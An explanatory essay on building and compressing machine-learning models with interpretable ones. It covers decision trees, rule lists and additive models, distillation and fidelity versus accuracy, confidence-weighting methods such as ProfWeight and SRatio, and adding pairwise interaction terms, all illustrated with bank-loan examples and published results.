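# Building and compressing models with the help of interpretable ones: methods, what is preserved, and how to check

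## Transparent models, teachers and students

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes the features of a case, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. Most models come from data alone, but some come partly from an existing model. When an engineer wants a version that runs on a phone, or one that a doctor can check line by line, it often helps to start from the model that already works. The new model may replace the old one, or it may serve only to help people understand the old one, which stays in use. These purposes need different tests, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up.

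A *transparent model* is one whose whole computation a person can read and follow. An *opaque model* is too large or complicated for a person to follow. Deep neural networks are opaque because they pass every input through many layers of weighted sums, and large ensembles are opaque because they combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of smaller models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also count even a simple formula as a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

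### The transparent models

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests. A bank's tree for loan applications might approve applicants with incomes under 20,000 only if they have a guarantor, and approve all others unless they missed more than two payments last year. Each application follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the tests on that path are the complete reason for the output.

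A *rule list* is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. A lender's rule list might be "If bankrupt in the last five years, refuse; else if three years in the same job, approve; else refuse." The order matters, because an applicant with a recent bankruptcy and three years in the same job is refused here but would be approved if the first two rules were swapped.

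A *sparse linear model* multiplies a handful of features by fixed weights, adds the results and ignores every other feature. The bank might give 3 points per year in the current job, subtract 5 per missed payment, and approve at 4 points or more. A model with small whole-number weights like these is called a scoring system. Rudin and colleagues note that doctors and courts use such systems partly because a person can memorise them.

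An *additive model* replaces each fixed weight with a curve. The curve for income, for example, might rise steeply up to 40,000 and then flatten. Readers can study each curve on its own because the model only adds them together. However, a sum of single-feature curves cannot represent an *interaction*, an effect of two features together. A large loan may be a serious risk at a low income but not at a high one, and adding an income curve to a loan-size curve cannot reproduce that pattern. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe additive models as deliberately avoiding interactions, while Rudin and colleagues use the name more loosely and allow terms for pairs of features.

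The last type of transparent model is the *short program*, such as one that calculates the monthly instalment, divides it by monthly income, and approves if the result is below 0.35. A tree that tests instalment and income separately would need many splits to approximate this rule.

A model can belong to one of these families and still be unreadable. A person can follow a complete tree with four levels of tests, which contains 15 tests, but nobody can follow one with twenty levels, which contains more than a million. Vidal and Ferry concede that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, only a general view that these families are comprehensible when they have few parameters. The families also suit different kinds of data. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for categorical data with complicated interactions, and additive models for continuous measurements such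 as medical records. All of these families need features that are meaningful individually. A five-leaf tree over the pixels of a photograph would be short but explain nothing, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

### Teachers, students and two scores

To train a transparent model directly, one looks for the function $f$ in the chosen family that makes this sum smallest (a simplified form of the one Rudin and colleagues give):

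$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)$$

Here $x_i$ is a case, $y_i$ is its true answer, the penalty grows with complexity (for example, the number of leaves), and the constant $C$ sets how much accuracy one will give up for a simpler model.

A *teacher* is an existing model $T$ whose outputs $T(x_i)$ stand in for the true answers $y_i$, or sit beside them. The new model $S$ that comes out of the training is the *student*, and the procedure is *distillation*. The inputs on which someone runs the teacher make up the *query set*. They need no labels, and that is much of the practical appeal. The bank learns whether a borrower repays only for loans it actually made, but it can run its teacher on anybody, including applicants it has made up. The teacher's output can also hold more than a bare label does: "refuse, with probability 0.55" marks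 a borderline case as borderline. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, combined both kinds of target in a weighted average and generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities. (They call the query set a "transfer set" and the teacher a "cumbersome model".)

Two scores then describe the student. *Accuracy* compares it with the world and *fidelity* compares it with the teacher:

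$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i)=y_i\big]\qquad\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i)=T(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two sides match and 0 when they differ, so fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the same quantities as one minus the probability of a mismatch. For models that output numbers, exact agreement is too strict, and Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, uses one minus the average of a loss that increases with the difference between the two outputs.

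A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the query set it was measured on. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants are borderline and the rest are obvious. A student with 95% fidelity over all applicants could disagree with the teacher on every borderline case, and those may be the only cases anyone wanted explained. Bewley describes a worse version of this problem for models that act, such as a driving program. A student that steers slightly differently reaches places on the road where the teacher would never have been, so its fidelity in the situations the teacher encounters can differ from its fidelity in those it encounters itself.

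### Three jobs

In the simplest case, both the original model and the new one are transparent. For example, the bank may want to add a term for the combined effect of income and loan size to its additive model, or reduce a tree from forty leaves to eight. Because both versions are readable, a person can compare them and see what changed, and no score can fully replace that comparison.

Turning an opaque model into a transparent one is harder. Most students are small networks trained to copy larger ones, and they are still opaque. Work on readable students grew out of a smaller field called rule extraction. Zhou, following an older classification, separates methods that extract rules from each unit inside the network ("decompositional") from methods that look only at inputs and outputs ("pedagogical"). In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) use a decompositional method and report a rule list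 that makes the same prediction as the network on any input. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik use a pedagogical method, TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying the network. Exact agreement is attractive, but it can make the student too large to understand. Craven and Shavlik warn that in some domains only a very large tree describes a network with high fidelity.

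The remaining task is to compress a network into a smaller one. Here the interpretable element is an explanation of the network, such as an *attribution*, a score for how much each internal part contributed to the output. If 40 of 500 units account for nearly all of the total score on loan decisions, an engineer can delete the other 460 and test what is left. The smaller network takes less compute to run but is about as opaque as the original. Ordinary compression needs no explanation, so an explanation is worth using only if it helps the engineer make better cuts than a cruder method would.

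### Replacing a teacher or explaining it

Say the bank's current model is an ensemble of 500 trees, and an analyst has distilled it into a single tree with six leaves. She tests both on 1,000 old loans with known outcomes. Each model outputs "will repay" or "will default".

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 755 | 95 |
| **Teacher wrong** | 105 | 45 |

The teacher is right on 850 loans and the student on 860. If the bank plans to retire the ensemble and use the tree, the tree passes. (A lead of ten loans in a thousand could easily be chance, but the bank loses nothing visible and gains a model that its staff can read.)

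Suppose the bank keeps the ensemble and gives the tree to a regulator as an account of how the ensemble decides. With only two possible outputs, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. That covers 800 loans, so fidelity is 80%. The tree gives a different answer from the ensemble for one applicant in five, so the same tree fails for this purpose. The 105 loans in the lower left are the most awkward. Perhaps the ensemble wrongly marks people down for having moved house recently, and the tree contains no test on addresses. Leaving this out makes the tree more accurate, but a regulator who relies on the tree will never find the fault. Bewley calls a student that outperforms its teacher "an actively bad result" when the aim is to understand the teacher.

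She could not have detected the problem from the two accuracies. With two possible outputs, a teacher that is right 85% of the time and a student that is right 86% of the time can agree on as few as 71% of cases, if their mistakes never coincide, or as many as 99%, if the teacher shares all the student's mistakes. Accuracy and agreement also differed in Craven and Shavlik's results, where one set of trees for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) was right on 87.6% of test examples but matched the networks on only 85.7%.

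Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the teacher makes a mistake, because a student that copies the mistake loses accuracy and one that corrects it loses fidelity. A student with 100% fidelity makes all the teacher's errors and so has exactly the teacher's accuracy. This matters in practice because several groups had found that extracted rules did better on new data than the networks they came from, and more fidelity would probably have made those rules worse. Zhou therefore separates rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims for a good readable model and should be evaluated without fidelity, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand the network and should be evaluated without accuracy.

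COMPAS, a proprietary score that influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions in the United States, illustrates the difference between explaining a model and replacing it. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, but the approximation failed as an explanation because ProPublica wrongly inferred from it that race was important to COMPAS in the same way. They also note that COMPAS seems to be no more accurate than a very sparse decision tree with a couple of variables. Such a tree therefore looks like a good replacement, and how often it agrees with COMPAS hardly matters.

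Bewley holds that there is no coherent halfway point between the two aims. This seems right as a guide to choosing the main score. In practice, a replacement may also have to preserve some particular behaviour of the old model, such as refusing whenever the law requires it. That is a separate requirement on a stated set of inputs, and an overall fidelity figure would be a poor way to check it.

### How the field got here

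Zhou traces this work to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine to extract rules that explained its inferences. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined an expert's rules with a network, extracted readable rules from the trained result, and tested the method on problems from molecular biology. TREPAN followed in 1996. The next work aimed to reduce the computing resources models needed, not to make them readable. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, observed that the best models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, far too big for a hearing aid or a handheld organiser, and proposed compressing them. According to the survey *Efficient Deep Learning* (2021), they used the ensemble to label synthetic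 data, then trained a small network on those labels. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, report that these small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate.

Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its present form in 2015, training the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities, usually on the original training data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Over the same decade, engineers handed much of the choice of data preparation, model types and settings to automated search, known as AutoML. Language models have since been used in that search too. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents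 invent new kinds of regression model and scored each one on how well it predicted and how well another language model could work out its behaviour from its printed text.

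## Deciding whether a transparent model needs a teacher

A student built to explain a model always has that model as its teacher, but a transparent replacement can be trained without one. The bank, for example, already has repayment records and could fit a six-leaf tree to them without building an ensemble. In published tests, using a teacher sometimes produced a better tree, often made no difference, and fairly often produced a worse one.

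### The direct control

The *direct control* is a student of the same type and size, trained only on the true labels. An analyst who distils an ensemble into a six-leaf tree should also fit a six-leaf tree to the repayment records and test both on the same held-out loans. The difference in accuracy between the two trees is the teacher's contribution, while the gap between the distilled tree and the ensemble is the accuracy the bank loses by using the readable model.

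The control has to be a serious attempt. It should get as much tuning as the distillation method, along with any extra data the teacher learned from. The fitting algorithm also matters. CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm since 1984, is greedy, meaning that it picks the best single split at each step and never revisits it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. If a size-limited tree grown this way performs poorly, it is therefore hard to tell whether the algorithm or the size limit caused the result.

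### Rudin's argument for doing without

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features. She finds that rule lists and logistic regression often predict about as well as deep networks on such data once it is properly prepared. In her work predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it brought much larger improvements. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, and her equally accurate alternative is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences. The CORELS algorithm, which finds the provably best rule list under a penalty on length, produced this list in under a minute.

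Rudin sees no reason to use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate transparent one exists. She suggests two possible rules. The stronger would forbid using the opaque model in that case, and the weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would make something close to the direct control a legal requirement.

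All this depends on such models existing, and Rudin's argument that they do is openly tentative. She calls the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best the *Rashomon set*. Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so this set may be large and its members may predict quite differently from one another. Such a set probably contains functions that simpler functions can approximate well, and those simpler functions then belong to the set too. Very different algorithms often have similar accuracy, which leads Rudin to suspect that large sets are common. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise in the data tends to increase the share of good models within a class such as decision trees, which is another reason to expect large sets.

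The argument shows at most that a good transparent model probably exists. Rudin concedes that finding one can be computationally hard and takes expertise in the subject, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. The accuracy gap can also be large in practice. *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2019) compared single CART trees with ensembles of 100 trees on six public datasets. On one, Waveform, the tree misclassified 25.4% of test cases and a random forest misclassified 10.9%.

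Even so, a teacher was not the obvious remedy there. A linear classifier trained directly on Waveform was wrong on 14.7%, so changing the type of student closed most of the gap. On their ovarian cancer dataset, the linear classifier's error was 1.6% against 15.6% for the tree, and it beat both ensembles. (A linear model over 4,000 features is hardly readable, but it does suggest trying a sparse one before training a teacher.)

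### What a teacher can add

A teacher can smooth out noise in the labels. Suppose one kind of applicant repays with probability 0.7. Each applicant's label is 1 or 0, with variance $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. If a teacher estimates the probability with a random error of standard deviation 0.05, the variance of its output is $0.05^2=0.0025$, which is 84 times smaller. One output from this teacher therefore estimates the probability as precisely as the average of 84 labels, and the bank can collect such outputs for unlabelled applicants too.

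The real gain is much smaller, because a student averages over many cases and the teacher's errors do not cancel out the way label noise does. The teacher learned from one set of records, so if it underrates people who have recently moved house, it underrates all of them. If its errors have variance $\sigma^2$, any two of them have correlation $\rho$, and it has a constant bias $b$, the expected squared error of its average over $n$ similar applicants is

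$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)+b^2.$$

In a leaf with 100 applicants, averaging their labels gives a squared error of $0.21/100=0.0021$. Averaging a teacher's predictions instead would give 0.000025 if its errors were independent and unbiased. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 0.0013, and adding a bias of 0.04 would raise it to about 0.0029, which is worse than the labels. In a leaf with only ten applicants, the same flawed teacher is much better than the labels, with an error of 0.0030 compared with 0.021. Smoothing therefore helps when labels are scarce relative to the size of the student. They are not scarce for a six-leaf tree fitted to 5,000 loans, which has more than 800 labels per leaf on average.

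Smoothing also does not fix the main weakness of a very small model, which is that it cannot represent the pattern. A tree with only six leaves cannot follow a complicated boundary, however clean the targets are.

Imitating a teacher's labels made little difference in tests by Dhurandhar and colleagues. They trained trees and linear classifiers on the labels predicted by boosted trees or random forests, and compared them with models trained directly on the original labels. Across 24 comparisons, error fell in seven, rose in five and did not change in twelve. Eight of the twelve ties had random forests as teachers, probably because a random forest reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, so its student learned from nearly the same labels as the directly trained model.

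### Weighting examples by a network's confidence

A teacher can also influence a student without supplying its targets. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, keep the true labels and use a network to decide how much each training example should count. Their method, ProfWeight, relies on *probes*, which are small linear classifiers that predict the label from the activity of a single layer. It works as follows:

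1. Train the network, freeze it, and fit a probe to each of its layers.
2. Train the simple model in the ordinary way and record its error.
3. Keep only the probes that are more accurate than the simple model by a chosen margin.
4. Give each example a weight equal to the average confidence of those probes in its true label.
5. Retrain the simple model on the weighted examples.

If three probes assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to a loan's true outcome, the loan's weight is their average, 0.8. A loan with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gets a weight of 0.3. The average includes earlier layers because the last layer of a very accurate network assigns a probability close to 1 to nearly every true outcome, and weights that are all close to 1 have almost no effect.

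This is roughly the opposite of boosting, which puts more weight on the examples the previous weak model got wrong. Dhurandhar (2018) explains in *Interpretability and performance* that if even an accurate network cannot resolve an example, the example's label is close to random and a small model is unlikely to learn it. The small model does better to concentrate on examples it can get right.

The most impressive result comes from a semiconductor plant, where models used 5,104 measurements to predict whether an etching process had removed too much metal from a wafer, too little, or the right amount. The team trained on the earlier 70% of about 100,000 wafers and tested on the later 30%. The network reached 91.2% accuracy, but the engineer preferred decision trees. A CART tree trained directly reached 74.3%, the best distilled tree 75.6%, and a tree trained with weights from the network's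 final layer 77.1%. With ProfWeight, the tree reached 87.3%.

That is a gain of 13 points over the direct control, but on one proprietary dataset that outsiders cannot check. The same work reports gains of 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The students there were small neural networks, which are not transparent. Part of the CIFAR-10 gains may also reflect extra data, because the teacher had learned from 30,000 images that the students and their controls never had.

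### Weighting by the ratio of confidences

ProfWeight gives a high weight to every example that is easy for the network, including those that the simple model already gets right. SRatio, the method that Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed a year later, divides by the simple model's own confidence:

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{average teacher confidence in the true label}}{\text{simple model's confidence in the true label}}$$

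The method weights each example by the ratio of the teacher's confidence to the simple model's, but sets the weight to zero if the ratio is above a cap $\beta$. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the simple model's is 0.3, the weight is 3. If both are 0.9, it is 1. If the teacher's is 0.95 and the simple model's is 0.05, the ratio is 19, so with a cap of 10 the method drops the example as too hard for the simple model. The teacher does not have to be a network. For an ensemble of 100 trees, the method averages confidence over partial ensembles of 10, 20, 30 trees and so on, leaving out any that do not beat the simple model by a set margin.

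SRatio never did worse than direct training in the 24 comparisons, whereas imitation sometimes does. But its gains were modest. For single trees, it reduced error by about 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with an initial gap of about 6.7 points between the trees and their teachers. In the best case, a tree for the Ionosphere dataset went from 10.95% error to 8.57%, close to its boosted-tree teacher's 8.10%. On Waveform, the tree improved only from 25.4% to 25.1%.

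Reweighting can help even though the test data keep their original proportions, possibly because CART is not guaranteed to find the tree with the fewest training errors at a given size. If an algorithm did find that tree, no set of weights could reduce those errors further, and any benefit would have to come from better generalisation. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that weights from an accurate model may steer a greedy algorithm towards better solutions. An exact algorithm like the one behind CORELS addresses the weakness of greedy search without a teacher, so it belongs in the control wherever the data are small enough for it to run.

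### Passing through models of intermediate size

*Multihop* (Dhurandhar and Pedapati, 2021) puts one or more models of intermediate size between the teacher and the student. For a teacher of 100 boosted trees, the intermediate model might be a smaller ensemble. At each step, the algorithm trains several candidates, keeps the one that leads to the best final student, and then considers only models simpler than that one. Each transfer can use imitation or weighting.

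Dhurandhar and Pedapati motivate the use of an intermediate model with a toy problem in which the teacher is a fifth-degree polynomial and the student a straight line. When they fitted the line directly to the teacher's noisy outputs, its mean squared error was 2.29. When they first fitted a cubic to the teacher and then the line to the cubic, the error fell by more than half. However, they had fitted the line with a loss that discounts distant points, while the test used squared error. When they fitted it by least squares, the two routes gave the same result, because the best line through the best cubic is also the best line through the original points. In this example, the intermediate model only compensates for a poor choice of loss, which least squares would have corrected with less computation. Dhurandhar and Pedapati reply that such mismatches between the training loss and the test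 measure are normal, because few learning algorithms minimise classification error itself.

Their real tests used CART trees of depth three on five public datasets. With a neural network as the teacher, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Network | Direct tree | Imitation | ProfWeight | Imitation, multi-hop | ProfWeight, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 71.8 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
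| Magic | 83.4 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| Higgs | 65.8 | 59.6 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Waveform | 85.1 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| Diabetes | 81.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

Imitating the network made the tree worse on every dataset. ProfWeight changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.0 points, far below 13 points. Intermediate models usually helped, but four of the ten multi-hop trees in the table were still less accurate than the direct tree. Boosted trees were better teachers, and all ten multi-hop trees trained from them beat the control. Across both kinds of teacher, the average gain from multi-hop transfer was about 1.4 points.

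Even this comparison gives the method an advantage, because with boosted trees as the teacher, the algorithm could try 20 candidates at each of up to three steps and keep the best. A fair control would train the same number of trees without a teacher, using varied settings, and also keep the best.

### Choosing the training distribution

*Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (Ghose and Ravindran, 2019) reduces the teacher's role further by discarding its predictions and keeping only its uncertainty about each training example. An optimiser searches for the mix of examples, from those the teacher is certain about to those it is not, that produces the best small model. In each round it proposes a distribution over the uncertainty scores, uses it to draw a training set from the real data, fits a model of the permitted size, and measures the model's accuracy on held-out data in their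 original proportions. The optimiser has only seven parameters to set, however many features the data have.

On a two-dimensional toy problem, a depth-5 CART tree trained normally had an F1 score of 0.63. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) The same algorithm at the same depth scored 0.77 when trained on the learned distribution, and the boosted teacher scored 0.84. On real datasets, Ghose and Ravindran report improvements in most cases, with the score occasionally more than doubling.

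They also found that the best training distribution for a small model generally differs from the one it will face in use, and that the advantage of training on a different distribution disappears as the model grows. Their earlier method chose the training distribution with a special kind of decision tree instead of a powerful teacher. The new method performs better, but the earlier work suggests that part of the gain comes from resampling and doesn't require an opaque model. As with multi-hop transfer, the search tries many students, so a single tree trained directly is a weak control.

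### Learning features from a teacher's attributions

For signals and images, the hard part is often finding features that a simple model can use. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, take the features from a network. A *wavelet* is a short wave-like shape. Stretched and shifted copies of it can add up to any signal, and the amount of each copy is called a coefficient. The method adjusts the wavelet's shape to minimise

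$$\text{reconstruction error}+\text{wavelet loss}+\gamma\sum_i\big\|\text{attributions of the coefficients of }x_i\big\|_1.$$

The first term ensures that the coefficients preserve the signal. The second keeps the shape a valid wavelet and favours few non-zero coefficients. The third, which comes from the teacher, favours shapes for which a few coefficients account for the network's output. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) identifies this term as the main difference from earlier adaptive wavelets, which used only the signals and not the outcome.

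Ha and colleagues report that simple models built on these wavelets predicted better than state-of-the-art neural networks in two scientific problems. In one, the student counts peaks in simulated maps of gravitational lensing to estimate cosmological parameters. In the other, it predicts from the fluorescence of a protein, clathrin, whether a cell will successfully take in an object. A student can beat its teacher here because the teacher only shapes the features, so the network's mistakes need not carry over into the predictions. The direct control for whether the teacher helps would be the same wavelet model with $\gamma$ set to zero, which a comparison with the network cannot replace.

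They also ran a simulation in which the correct wavelet was known, and the method came close to it from several starting points. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose $\lambda$ (the strength of the preference for few coefficients) and $\gamma$ by how close the resulting wavelet was to the correct one, which is unknown in a real problem.

### Tabular foundation models as teachers

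The strongest recent teachers for small tables of data are *tabular foundation models*, large networks, often trained on synthetic tables, that take a whole labelled dataset as input and predict new rows without further training. Such a teacher adds what it learned from other tables, which the bank's own labels do not contain.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested four teachers on 153 classification datasets. It measured AUC, which for a yes/no task is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best teacher averaged 0.908. XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, averaged 0.872 when trained directly and 0.882 as that teacher's student. The student's advantage over CatBoost, the strongest directly trained baseline at 0.876, came almost entirely from datasets with 21 features or fewer. On one dataset with 1,558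 features, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the student 0.950. Each figure comes from a single run, and the baselines were not tuned for individual datasets.

A foundation model that labels rows already in its input returns their known labels with near certainty, so the student learns nothing new. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and had the teacher label each part using only the other four. They also found, on five small datasets with small neural networks as students, that dropping the teacher's probabilities raised AUC from 0.829 to 0.863. As their loss function is written, the student then learns only from the true labels, weighted by how unsure the teacher is, which is close to ProfWeight.

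None of these students is transparent, since each boosted ensemble had up to 300 trees. The students in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) aren't transparent either. It converts its model into a small network or a tree ensemble and reports performance close to the original. Work on readable students has begun. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses a foundation model as the teacher to choose the interactions in an additive model.

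### When a teacher is worth its cost

Rudin accepts using opaque models to find out how much accuracy a problem allows, and this is a sensible first use for one. If a well-built transparent model trained directly on the data comes within about a point of the opaque model's accuracy, there is little to gain from using the opaque model as a teacher.

If the gap is large, its cause matters more than its size. The analyst can train the direct student on half the labels and then on all of them. If accuracy is still rising with the full set, more labels would help, and a teacher that labels the bank's unlabelled applicants may be a cheap substitute. The case for a teacher is stronger if it has learned from data that is unavailable to the student. If accuracy has levelled off but a larger student does better, the size limit is the problem, and another type of model or better features will probably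 help more than any teacher. If neither more data nor a larger student helps much, the fitting algorithm may be at fault, and an exact solver or a reweighting method is worth trying.

The teacher must also clearly outperform the direct student on held-out data, and it should label only cases it did not train on. Using a teacher means training and tuning it, repeating that for each part of the data if it labels the parts in turn, and redoing all of this when the data change. A team that has already built an opaque model as a benchmark has done most of this work, so ProfWeight or SRatio adds little more than a few extra fits of a small tree.

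## Enlarging or shrinking a model that is already transparent

Suppose the bank's additive model is readable but makes slightly too many mistakes. The bank can keep the model, study its mistakes, and add one more readable part to deal with them. It can also shorten a readable model that has grown too long to explain. Even if the model is readable both before and after an edit, a small change can alter the meaning of parts that nobody edited, and the two versions can look contradictory while giving identical predictions.

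### Growing a model from its errors

To grow a model by residuals, an analyst fits a simple model and calculates its *residuals*, which are the true outcomes minus the model's predictions. She then looks for one readable term that predicts the residuals and adds it to the model. She repeats this until another term no longer lowers the error on held-out data.

Suppose that two yes/no features, a recent house move and a missed payment, occur in all four combinations equally often among the bank's borrowers.

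| Borrower | Default rate | Additive fit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| House move only | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Missed payment only | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The overall default rate is 0.4. Borrowers who moved default at an average rate of 0.6 and the others at 0.2, so the model adds 0.2 for a move and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. The same holds for a missed payment. The model therefore predicts 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.0 for borrowers with neither and 0.8 for those with both, and no other sum of two separate effects has a smaller squared error. The remaining differences between the actual rates and these predictions are the interaction, and adding a two-by-two table of them makes the model exact.

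The additive fit already accounts for eight ninths of the variance between the four rates, but it predicts no defaults in a group where one borrower in ten defaults. A good average fit can therefore still be badly wrong for a particular group.

The search has to examine both features together, because the pattern in the residuals doesn't show up in either one alone. Among borrowers who moved, the residuals are −0.1 and 0.1, which average zero, and every other row and column also averages zero. Adding another single-feature curve would therefore not help, and a greedy tree fitted to the residuals would gain nothing from its first split.

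Trying a different scale first can also make a new interaction term unnecessary. In this example each feature triples the default rate (0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9), so a model that adds effects on the logarithm of the rate fits all four groups with no interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, make the same point about the product of two features, whose logarithm is a sum. Additive classifiers usually use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on that scale this example still has some interaction.

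### Ranking the pairs with FAST

A dataset with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, and fitting a full interaction term for each one is slow. FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, uses a crude substitute to decide which pairs deserve a term:

1. Fit one curve per feature and calculate the residuals.
2. For each pair, cut the range of each feature once, which divides the cases into four blocks, and predict the average residual in each block.
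3. Try every combination of cuts and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.
4. Rank the pairs by how small that sum is.

Each of the two yes/no features can be cut in only one place, so the blocks are the four groups in the table. With 1,000 borrowers, the sum of squared errors falls from 160 to 150. The remaining 150 comes from differences in outcome between borrowers in the same group, which no model of these two features can remove.

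FAST is quick because it stores running totals and can calculate any block's average from them without going back through the data. On 10,000 synthetic cases it took about ten seconds, while a more thorough method took almost a week. FAST put ten of the eleven true pairs at the top of its list but ranked a false pair above the eleventh. The ranking needs a lot of data when there are many features. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, it needed about a million cases to become reasonably good.

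Correlated features cause a different problem, which is false interactions. If income and spending rise together, a real interaction between income and loan size will produce an apparent one between spending and loan size. This can happen with any method that examines pairs in isolation. In one of Lou and colleagues' simulations, the weight of such a false pair shrank quickly once the model fitted all the chosen pairs together.

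They then compared additive models with and without pairs on ten datasets. Adding pairs reduced the error to, on average, 84% of the plain additive model's for regression and 81% for classification, very close to random forests at 83% and 79%. Much of this reduction came from two datasets, Pole and Letter, where the error roughly halved. On the other eight, it fell by 2% to 26%.

These models were also large, because they used every pair on the datasets with few features and 1,000 pairs on the rest. Pole has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so 1,000 pairs include most of them and the ranking hardly matters. The error on Pole was 21.6 without pairs, 11.4 with randomly chosen pairs and 10.6 with pairs chosen by FAST. This is good evidence for including pairs but weak evidence that FAST ranks them well.

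### What happens to the old curves

To save time, Lou and colleagues freeze the single-feature curves before fitting the pairs, which also preserves the curves exactly. If an analyst refits everything together, the curves can change for no reason in the data. For example, the four default rates above also equal a baseline of 0.1, plus 0.2 for a house move, plus 0.2 for a missed payment, plus 0.4 for having both. They also equal a baseline of 0.1, plus 0.6 for each feature, minus 0.4 for anyone with at least one. The predictions are identical, but the effect of a house move is 0.4 in the original version, 0.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third. Someone who compared the model before and after refitting might conclude that the new term had halved the importance of moving house.

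Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity with *purification*. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of an interaction table into the corresponding single-feature curve, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero. The model's predictions don't change. All three versions above end with the same interaction table, with entries of ±0.1, and the same effect of 0.4.

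Purification can make a large difference. In a model of Californian house prices, the term for location placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification removed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Freezing the curves first reduces the problem without eliminating it. In a model of intensive care deaths fitted in two stages, purification still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

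A purified curve depends on how common each kind of case is. If only one borrower in ten had moved house and, independently, one in ten had missed a payment, the purified effect of each would be 0.24 instead of 0.4, even with the same four default rates. We can therefore compare two versions of a model only after purifying both with the same distribution of cases.

Adding a pairwise term changes what an existing curve means, even if the curve is frozen. Before the term is added, the 0.4 is the whole effect of a house move in the model. Afterwards it is an average over borrowers, with an effect of 0.2 for those who have missed no payments and 0.6 for the rest.

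### Taking interactions from a foundation model

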